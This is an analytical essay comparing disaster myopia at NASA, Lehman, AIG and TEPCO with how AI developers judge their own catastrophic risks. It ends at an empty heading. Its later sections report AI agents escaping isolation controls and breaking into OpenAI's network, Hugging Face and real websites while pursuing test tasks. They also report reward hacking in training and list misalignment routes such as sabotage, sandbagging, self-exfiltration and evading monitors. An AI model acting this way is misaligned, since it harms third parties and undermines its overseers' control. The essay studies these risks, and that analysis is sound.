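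The engineers could have made a better case with data they already had. The charts they discussed that night showed temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, with no apparent pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged the rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

### Lehman and AIG

In the summer of 2007, more than a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, some of its executives began to worry that it could not pay for all the deals it had promised to finance. Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, observed that a firm limits how much it puts into one kind of investment because "Markets do seize up". Valukas (2010), the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported the remark in his congressional testimony. He found that Lehman had gone ahead with dozens of deals that far exceeded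 one business unit's limits.

Lehman's stress tests left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property, and Valukas called them "at best" meaningless. Lehman had designed the tests for investments it traded regularly, which is an innocent explanation for the omission but not for the failure to correct it. His full report describes an experimental test that did include the missing assets, but Lehman's senior managers never saw the result. That test showed losses of up to $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from property and private companies that the usual tests left out.

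Officials didn't insist on action either. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes the examiner's account of two tests that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed. Lehman failed both and then another, but passed one that it ran with its own assumptions.

Acting on these warnings would have meant giving up a strategy of rapid growth in property and corporate lending. Valukas thought the decision to exceed the limits was a business judgement, not a breach of the directors' legal duties. The executives may have believed in the strategy, but when the bank repeated a failed test on easier terms, it was at least not looking hard for problems.

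The insurer AIG is a weaker example. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on bonds, to banks that held securities backed by American mortgages. According to the Lowy Institute, Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit that sold the swaps, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly see a reasonable scenario in which AIG would end up "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

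AIG could run out of cash long before any of the securities defaulted. Many of its contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral if the market value of the insured securities fell. If AIG had insured $10 billion of securities and their market price dropped by a fifth, it might have had to find $2 billion at once, even if every mortgage behind them could still be paid in full. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had already asked AIG for cash before Cassano gave his assurance. Such demands were a major reason why AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008.

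Cassano told the official inquiry in 2010 that he had meant what he said and had not expected actual economic losses (Insurance Journal, *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis*, 2010). He also said that AIG had noticed lending standards getting worse in 2005 and cut back its sales, and that the securities it had insured before then remained sound. This defends his opinion about defaults fairly well, but it doesn't answer the question about cash. Prosecutors never charged him. AIG paid him a consulting fee of $1 million a month until as late as September 2008, according to Life Insurance International, so dismissing the danger did not immediately end his income, though the fee isn't evidence of what he believed in 2007.

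Several of AIG's most senior executives told the inquiry that they had not known about the cash terms until that summer. If so, AIG's own contracts showed how the firm could fail, but these executives could not have dismissed the danger earlier because they did not know about it.

Personal gain is easier to suspect at Lehman and AIG, where pay depended on profits, than at NASA or TEPCO. Protecting the organization from a cost or an embarrassment is a plausible motive in almost all of these cases. No senior decision-maker admitted in any of the investigations that he had believed the warning and ignored it. Few people would write that down, so we can't infer much from the lack of an admission.

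### The plant on higher ground

Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, and a tsunami of about 13 metres struck it. The plant stood on ground 14.8 metres high, but the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, so the water stopped less than a metre below the main site. Some water came in through a seawater channel and flooded part of one basement, but all three reactors shut down safely. More than 300 local people took shelter at the plant.

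When Tohoku Electric planned Onagawa in the late 1960s, the records it consulted suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. By later accounts, a former vice-president, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on a site almost 15 metres high because he knew of a great tsunami in 869. At about the same time, TEPCO was building at Fukushima, where it cut a bluff of around 35 metres down to 10, partly because this made it cheaper to pump up seawater for cooling.

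Hirai had a vivid example in mind and enough authority to get his way, and he raised the matter before construction, when changing the height was relatively cheap and did not imply that a running plant was unsafe. Muto heard the estimate for his site after its six reactors had been operating for decades. This suggests that a firm should look for failure scenarios before it has much invested in the answer. But Hirai chose the height more by judgement than by calculation, and if no large tsunami had come in the plant's lifetime, people might remember him for wasting money on pumping.

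The owner of the Tokai nuclear plant acted on a new tsunami estimate at about the same time as TEPCO was waiting for its review. The local government published the estimate for the nearby coast in 2007, and the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The wave that came in 2011 was 5.4 metres high. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, and one of the three pumps for the emergency generators flooded, but the other two kept working. The case shows that a Japanese nuclear company could act on a new estimate without waiting for the science to be settled. It isn't proof that TEPCO's managers were unusually careless, because Tokai's owner faced a much smaller expense.

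### Warnings that nobody investigates

In hindsight, a correct warning stands out from the other estimates a firm had. TEPCO had the 15.7-metre estimate, but it also had estimates of 5.4 to 6.1 metres and one of around 9 metres, based on the tsunami of 869. A 9-metre tsunami would not have reached the reactor buildings. The water rose to about 14 metres, which makes the highest estimate look more accurate than it was, because that estimate assumed a much weaker earthquake than the one that occurred.

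Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* by asking people whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged the question beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others considered the same evidence after learning that a flood had happened, and a majority called the decision not to pay negligent.

Hindsight can also affect broader explanations. An International House of Japan follow-up to the Fukushima inquiries (2026) quotes American experts who considered the lack of a strong safety culture an important cause of the accident. They may be right, but investigators who know a plant has melted down will probably find signs of a weak culture there, and they seldom look for the same signs at plants that have had no accident.

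Even an investigator free of hindsight bias would see a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters. Suppose five hundred plants are each warned of an accident that has a one in five hundred chance of happening each year, and all of them decide to do nothing. In ten years, about ten plants will have the accident, and each inquiry will find a warning that managers ignored. Nobody will investigate the other 490 or so. Someone who reads only the ten reports may conclude that ignoring a warning usually ends in disaster, when it did so in about 2 per cent of cases.

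The managers in this example were still wrong to do nothing, if the figures for Fukushima are a guide. Protecting all five hundred plants at ¥50 billion each would have cost ¥25 trillion, while ten accidents at ¥13.3 trillion each cost ¥133 trillion. But if each plant's yearly chance of an accident had been one in fifty thousand, the expected loss over ten years would have been only about ¥1.3 trillion, and the managers would have been right to do nothing. An accident could still have happened at one of the plants, and the inquiry would have found the same ignored warning.

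Thiokol's engineers weakened their case against launching Challenger by looking only at flights with damaged O-rings, and anyone who studies only the dismissed warnings that preceded disasters makes the same mistake. Researchers would learn more from warnings collected before the outcome was known. The reverse stress tests of British banks would be a good start, because most of the banks will survive and the sample would not be limited to failures.

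## Whether the conditions for disaster myopia hold at AI developers

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have not had a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, so no inquiry has searched their internal records for ignored warnings. We can still check whether they work under the conditions that Guttentag and Herring think encourage disaster myopia.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, comes close to such a check. He lists the reasons firms in other industries neglect rare disasters and asks which apply to AI developers. He works for a company that insures AI systems and he favours compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the answer. Most of his evidence on psychology comes from studies of entrepreneurs, managers and insurance buyers, and he applies it to AI developers by analogy.

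His direct evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is weaker. It includes press reports that companies rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Those experts could want more safety research without thinking that the companies underestimate the danger.

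### No disaster to remember

When Trout wrote, the AI industry had not had a major accident, and no firm had more than a few years' experience with the technology. Incidents since then have been far smaller than the disasters experts warn of. Trout cites research finding that older firms manage rare dangers better in industries where catastrophes have already happened.

His main comparison is with American nuclear power. From 1975, the law made plant owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, through premiums due only after the accident. Each owner therefore had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants, but they formed no effective body to police one another until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They then set up an institute to inspect plants, and their mutual insurer now uses its inspections when setting premiums. The owners may have needed a vivid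 example before they took the danger seriously, or they may have seen it earlier but been unable to agree on who should pay for precautions.

Films and novels have described AI catastrophes for decades, so one may be easier to imagine now than a default by Mexico was in 1980. The availability heuristic may therefore lead some people to overestimate the danger. Developers have no past catastrophe to use as data, so they could err in either direction.

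### Evidence that arrives too late

The causes of an AI failure can change with every new model, so developers have even less usable history than banks do. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, notes that large language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023 and can now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out a series of actions on their own. The absence of a disaster in 2023 is therefore poor evidence about the risks of current models.

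Anthropic has had trouble finding out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

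Developers have an advantage over banks because they can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, while a bank cannot rehearse a national default. This testing should turn some uncertainty into measurable risk. But Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Such assessments leave more room for motivated reasoning.

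### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Rivalry between AI developers is easier to document. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy setting out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early statement that the policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

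Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. But Anthropic had previously committed to stronger protection against theft by foreign states, and now only recommends it for the industry.

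Anthropic explained the decision by saying that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that politicians had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described its highest level of security as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and perhaps leave less responsible developers in the lead.

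In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, says he saw it mainly as a way to correct design flaws. But he also thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but decided it was better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have kept.

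The revision is strong evidence that rivalry penalises delay, but Anthropic described the danger in the same announcement, so the revision is poor evidence of disaster myopia. Anthropic is more like a lender that sees the risk of a shock and cuts its price anyway to keep customers. The argument about rivals also suits a company that wants to carry on, so motivated reasoning may have made it seem stronger than it is.

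Karnofsky also describes how the pledge affected judgements of danger. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. The trading manager who would lose half her bonus by calling a scenario plausible was in the same position. Few senior insiders admit to such pressure, and his account is the most direct evidence that an AI developer has a reason to dismiss its own failure scenarios. But he was defending a revision that removed the pressure, so he had some reason to emphasise it.

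Without the pledge, Anthropic has less to lose by answering honestly, but the answer also has less effect on what the company does. A British bank has to take measures if its own estimate of a danger exceeds its tolerance, whereas Anthropic can now go ahead once it has explained its decision in a published risk report.

### Rivals with different estimates

Delay may threaten a start-up's survival more than the risk of an accident does. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms take more care if they mainly fear being bankrupted by an accident, and less if they mainly fear being bankrupted by poor profits. Suppose a six-month delay for safety work would remove a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous accident but raise a start-up's chance of running out of money from 5 to 15 per cent. The delay would make the firm less likely to survive, even though it might spare other people a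 disaster.

In a race, the most optimistic developer can also end up deciding whether a risky model is released. For example, five developers might put the chance of a catastrophe from a certain kind of model at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5 per cent, when the true chance is 2 per cent. Their estimates are right on average, but if each developer will release the model only when its own estimate is below 1 per cent, the one with the lowest estimate will release it, and everyone will bear the risk.

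Adding developers makes such a mistake more likely. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five developers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65 per cent with ten. The risk rises even if developers aren't myopic on average and don't care about money. Trout gives the example of an idealistic founder who wrongly believes he has made a superhuman system safe and releases it for the good of humanity.

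### Shares and public offerings

Guttentag and Herring worried about bankers whose pay depended on one year's results. Many people at AI start-ups instead hold shares in a company that has not yet gone public. Suppose an employee's shares will be worth $5 million when her company goes public next year. Delaying the listing to improve safeguards would cut the share price by a fifth and cost her $1 million. Going ahead without the delay would add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that made the shares worthless, which would cost her $50,000 on average. She would gain financially from the delay only if that chance exceeded 20 per cent.

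An AI developer's valuation can be sensitive to delay because it depends heavily on expected growth. Trout calculates that in early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue. They were paying mostly for future sales, and a rival that caught up during a pause could take many of them.

But employees who can't easily sell their shares before the offering wait longer for their money than a banker with an annual cash bonus, and they would lose it if an accident happened first. Regulators recommend similar deferred pay for bankers. These employees should therefore have the strongest reason to dismiss a danger when they expect it to surface after they have sold.

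There is little evidence that owning shares has affected anyone's judgement. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that people discussing the dropped pledge had failed to mention that Anthropic's leaders had an obvious conflict of interest, since they would become very rich when the company went public. The commenter offered no evidence that this had influenced the decision. Trout points to a motive other than money. The leaders of these companies seem to believe that whoever wins the race will largely decide humanity's future. A leader who sincerely fears a catastrophe, and who trusts herself more than her rivals, also has a reason to believe that the next model is safe enough.

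### Whether a developer can stop in time

AI developers make a similar kind of revocable commitment if they rely on being able to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it considered a pause appropriate, even if its policy did not require one.

A company that runs a model on computers it controls can cut off its customers much faster than a bank could get its money out of Mexico. But it has to notice the danger first, and Anthropic's biological tests suggest that a company might spend many months unsure whether the danger exists.

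Some mistakes are also irreversible. If a thief copies a model, the company can't switch off the stolen copy. Karnofsky thinks that within about two years Anthropic could have models that need protection from state-backed thieves. He sees no plausible way to protect them by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

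The company also has to be willing to stop. Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like Anthropic's will make any leading developer pause alone for long. OpenAI has since paused some of its training after security incidents, starting with a two-week pause announced in August 2026. Developers can therefore stop for a while, but it is less clear that one would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

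Calling in loans worked for one bank but not for all banks at once, whereas pausing works better for AI developers if they all do it. If only one pauses, it removes only the danger from its own models, and the others may overtake it. If all paused, the danger from new models would fall and none would be overtaken. A developer that counts on being able to pause may therefore be right that pausing would remove the danger from its own model but wrong about how much this would reduce the overall danger.

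### A loss larger than the company

The owners of an AI developer have limited liability, as a bank's shareholders do, so they too may gain by taking a risk even if they estimate it correctly. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so their own expected loss is $10 billion.

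If safeguards costing $30 billion would remove the danger, society as a whole would gain $70 billion by paying for them, but the shareholders would lose $20 billion. The shareholders would gain only if the chance of harm were above 3 per cent. Many of the people harmed would never have dealt with the company, whereas a bank's creditors can at least ask for higher interest if they think it is taking too much risk.

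This example seems to contradict Trout's conclusion that limited assets are not the main problem in the industry, but he tested a liability of only $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, though many start-ups could not. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Both conclusions seem reasonable for a liability of that size. In the example, however, $20 billion of insurance would cover 0.2 per cent of the harm, and even the richest company could not pay for the rest.

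Developers might also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them. It might provide emergency services, compensate victims or give a damaged developer favourable contracts, especially if it thought the industry vital to national security. However, Trout notes that the public might demand harsh new rules instead, which would make a rescue less likely. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thinks the prospect of such a reaction will make developers want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island". But an accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, so each suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

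### A catastrophe that would strike the developers too

The comparison with bankers is weakest for the worst disasters. A trader who ruins her bank can find another job. If an AI system killed everyone, it would kill the people who built it, and no government would be left to rescue them, so they should have a stronger reason for caution than bankers do. But a cyberattack or an epidemic that did $10 trillion of harm might leave the company's directors unhurt. Even when the risk is extinction, a director who thinks only of herself and her family ignores almost all of the loss.

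Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger doesn't restrain developers once they are in a race. The argument is purely theoretical, but simple numbers can illustrate it. Suppose two developers are racing to deploy a powerful system. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 unless its system causes a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would mean a loss of 2,000 for each developer. A developer that goes first can expect 90 from the prize and a loss of 200 from the danger, or −110 overall. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −200, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Going first is better by 90, and would be even if the catastrophe were ten times worse, which Tan calls a cancellation effect.

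The effect depends on each developer being certain that its rival will go ahead. Otherwise, waiting is better whenever the developer thinks the chance of the rival deploying is below 55 per cent. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan cites a competing model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model applies to the choice before a race begins, whereas his developers are already in one.

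One optimistic rival could restore Tan's result. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent expects to gain 79 by deploying, so it will go ahead whatever anyone else does. The others then know that waiting won't protect them. Competition from myopic banks put similar pressure on prudent lenders.

Tan expects smaller disasters to leave the race unchanged, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Based on the availability heuristic, we would expect them to make developers more careful for a while. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 slightly support the second prediction, but short pauses are weak evidence about a race that may last for years.

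AI developers also differ from bankers in how openly they discuss the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Karnofsky says many people at Anthropic are genuinely trying to reduce the risk, and some critics of the dropped pledge said people had chosen their careers partly because of that pledge. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies have simply forgotten the danger or rounded its probability down to zero.

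But a person can take the overall danger seriously and still dismiss it each time she makes a decision. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over fifty model releases. Each release then carries a chance of about 0.2 per cent. A developer that tolerated 0.5 per cent per release could approve all fifty while still believing that the total chance was 10 per cent.

### The charge of exaggeration

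Critics also accuse AI developers of exaggerating the danger. A company that warns its product could threaten civilization also tells investors that the product is extremely powerful. It might favour expensive safety rules because it can afford them more easily than smaller rivals can. If the critics are right, chief executives' alarming statements are advertising or lobbying, and are weak evidence of what the executives believe.

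Some evidence doesn't fit the view that AI companies warn of catastrophe to obtain strict rules or publicity. Trout cites a report in *Time* that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules. That would be odd if the warnings were meant to obtain strict rules, though a company might want some rules and oppose others. People with much less to gain from publicity have also given high estimates of the risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023. In a survey that year of people at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

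These estimates don't prove that the danger is real, since experts can share a mistake. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who dismiss the danger as "mere science fiction". But even if those critics are right, that doesn't show that the chief executives are insincere.

The same company could exaggerate danger in public and play it down in its formal assessments. A chief executive risks little by warning about AI in general, and the warning may attract investors, but a finding that her company's next model is dangerous could delay its launch. To find out whether this happens, we would have to compare what developers say about AI in general with what they conclude about their own models, especially when an alarming conclusion would lose them money.

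## How AI developers have judged their own failure scenarios

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish assessments of the harm their models could do, so we can compare what they wrote with what happened. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model (one that acts in ways its developer would object to) as very low. Earlier that month, models OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic soon discovered that its own models had done something similar.

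### What developers have to write down

The European Union's rules resemble the British rules for banks. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that signs the code commits to identifying a model's severe risks, writing scenarios for each one and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the developer must eventually estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI,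 before putting the model on the market.

This gives the developer much the same role that the PRA gives a bank. The developer writes the scenario, estimates its probability and decides how much risk to accept. Like the PRA, the AI Office may find it hard to overrule a low estimate.

California's September 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires less. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*, covered developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

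California requires AI developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, as *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, so one that explains its method honestly but misjudges the risk has still met most of California's requirements.

Inside the companies, the people who run the business also make the final decision. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator TheZvi, one team at Anthropic tests the model, another criticises the results, a Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them, and the chief executive decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide.

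### Eight routes to a catastrophe

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and safeguards. Less often, it publishes a risk report covering all its models. Anthropic (2025) tried out the risk report format on Claude Opus 4, when none of its policies depended on the report's conclusions. It published its first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a second, 186 pages long, in August.

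According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, or tamper with the data Anthropic uses to train them. It could copy itself out of the company, or run inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions within governments.

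Anthropic's main argument against all eight scenarios is that its current models are bad at acting in secret. They struggle to reason about hard problems without writing the reasoning down, to disguise what they are doing, and to misbehave only on a few well-chosen occasions. Anthropic's tests would therefore probably have revealed a model that had harmful aims most of the time. Anthropic is less confident that they would have revealed one that has such aims only in certain circumstances, but it expects its monitoring to catch most attempts to act on them.

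TheZvi objects that most of the evidence comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. Its later results add to this concern. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

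The list of eight may also be incomplete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds Anthropic's argument about unlisted routes unsatisfying. TheZvi similarly argues that preparing for eight named dangers is little evidence that a developer is ready for the next one, because it can prepare only for dangers it has thought of. A bank protected against defaults by eight borrowers could likewise lose money if a ninth defaulted.

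### Comparing a model with the last one

Developers often rate alignment risk with a shorter argument than the full discussion in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 had posed very low risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour, so Opus 5 also posed very low risk.

Comparing a new model with an older one saves a great deal of work, and it is reasonable when the older model is stronger and the developer has assessed it well. But any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the next. Small increases in risk can also build up. If each of five successive models is 50 per cent riskier than the one before, and assessors see no important change each time, the fifth is about 7.6 times as risky as the original. Similarly, NASA's engineers approved damage to the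 O-rings by comparing it with damage they had already accepted.

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 to decide whether Opus 5 could help someone develop a new biological weapon. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and sometimes better. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 weaker in this field, and cited that judgement to explain why it ran only automated tests, without human experts.

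Part of the evidence came from a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of thirty harmless proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all thirty in its one attempt. Opus 5 produced seventeen unranked designs in one of its two attempts. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

Two failures are not much evidence, because a model that could complete the task half the time would still fail twice in a row 25 per cent of the time. TheZvi adds in *Claude Opus 5* that a competent user would not have watched the model do nothing for eight hours and then given up. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated these experiments at scale. The assessors accepted thin evidence for the more convenient answer, though Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, since it also drew on wider experience with the two models.

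Anthropic treated an inconvenient result more sceptically. When it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to influence people online, a version without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms seem fair. To tell whether this was motivated reasoning, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have made the same criticisms of a test on which the model had scored poorly.

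### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's wording changed gradually in 2026.

| Month | Models | Rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
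| August | All models in the risk report | Low |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

Claude Opus 5.5 received the same rating, low, later in September. Anthropic's earlier ratings came with important qualifications. In the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, for example, it told readers that the risk had risen even though the label had not, but didn't say by how much. Suppose "very low" covers anything below one in 1,000 a year. A new model could then raise the risk from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000, a fiftyfold increase, without changing the label. A bank that tolerates a one in 200 chance of failure at least has a figure that others can check its estimate against.

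Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating in August. According to TheZvi, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but chose "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments.

This is a sensible way to treat a rare danger, because the chance that an argument is wrong can matter more than the probability it supports. Suppose the arguments put the risk at one in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they are unsound and the real risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,700, nearly six times the original estimate. Anthropic could have done the same calculation in July, though it had less reason then to doubt its arguments.

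### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, taking many actions in a row without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete the tests.

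OpenAI had clearly considered this danger, since it had built controls to keep the models off the internet. But it misjudged how likely those controls were to fail, and some of its staff had seen them failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, says that around the end of May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

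That decision was a plausibility judgement, although probably nobody called it one. It didn't involve a board of directors or a published report. Suppose that stopping the test for a day would have cost OpenAI $100,000 in lost work, and that a break-in at another company would cause $20 million of harm. Stopping would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a break-in by more than 0.5 percentage points. If OpenAI expected to bear only a quarter of the harm, it would have gained from stopping only if the reduction was more than 2 percentage points.

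We don't know how likely the staff on call thought it was. They may have seen many false alarms and taken this for another. If they hadn't heard what the other team found in May, they had only part of the evidence, like the traders who kept buying mortgage securities while their own banks' lenders were pulling back. Or they may have understood the danger but been reluctant to interrupt an important test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

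OpenAI's training methods may have made the problem harder to see. The company found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. An agent that gets its answers by breaking a rule can score the same as one that has become better at the task, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen progress.

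OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. A developer that relies on switching off a dangerous model needs to discover the danger sooner.

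### What Anthropic found when it looked

The news from OpenAI then prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. As TheZvi describes, it found that in one set of evaluations its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that they broke into real websites on three occasions. Anthropic had not noticed any of this before the review. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

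Three break-ins in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, or 0.002 per cent. Anthropic had reported in the Opus 5 system card that monitoring caught the model trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked. The two figures measure different things, but a rate close to zero can still produce several break-ins when a developer runs its models often enough. A reader who rounds 0.01 per cent down to zero is using the threshold heuristic.

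The incidents also don't fit well with Anthropic's eight routes. TheZvi points out that Anthropic's account of misalignment concentrates on a model that means to do harm, while in the incidents the models did harm while trying to finish a task. Anthropic could fairly reply that the eight routes all lead to catastrophes, and that a few break-ins are not a catastrophe. But an agent that breaks into a power company to finish a task may do great damage without meaning to.

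According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed another problem it had found late, an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had argued that its filters and other safeguards kept this risk low, and it changed an earlier risk rating because of the gap. During that time, an outsider who saw no attack might have concluded that the safeguards were working.

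These failures are evidence that developers overestimated how well their controls and monitoring worked. They are weaker evidence that developers underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, because much more would have to go wrong to cause one. They also reveal little about motive, because nobody at Anthropic gained from leaving its models connected to the internet by mistake.

### Signs of caution

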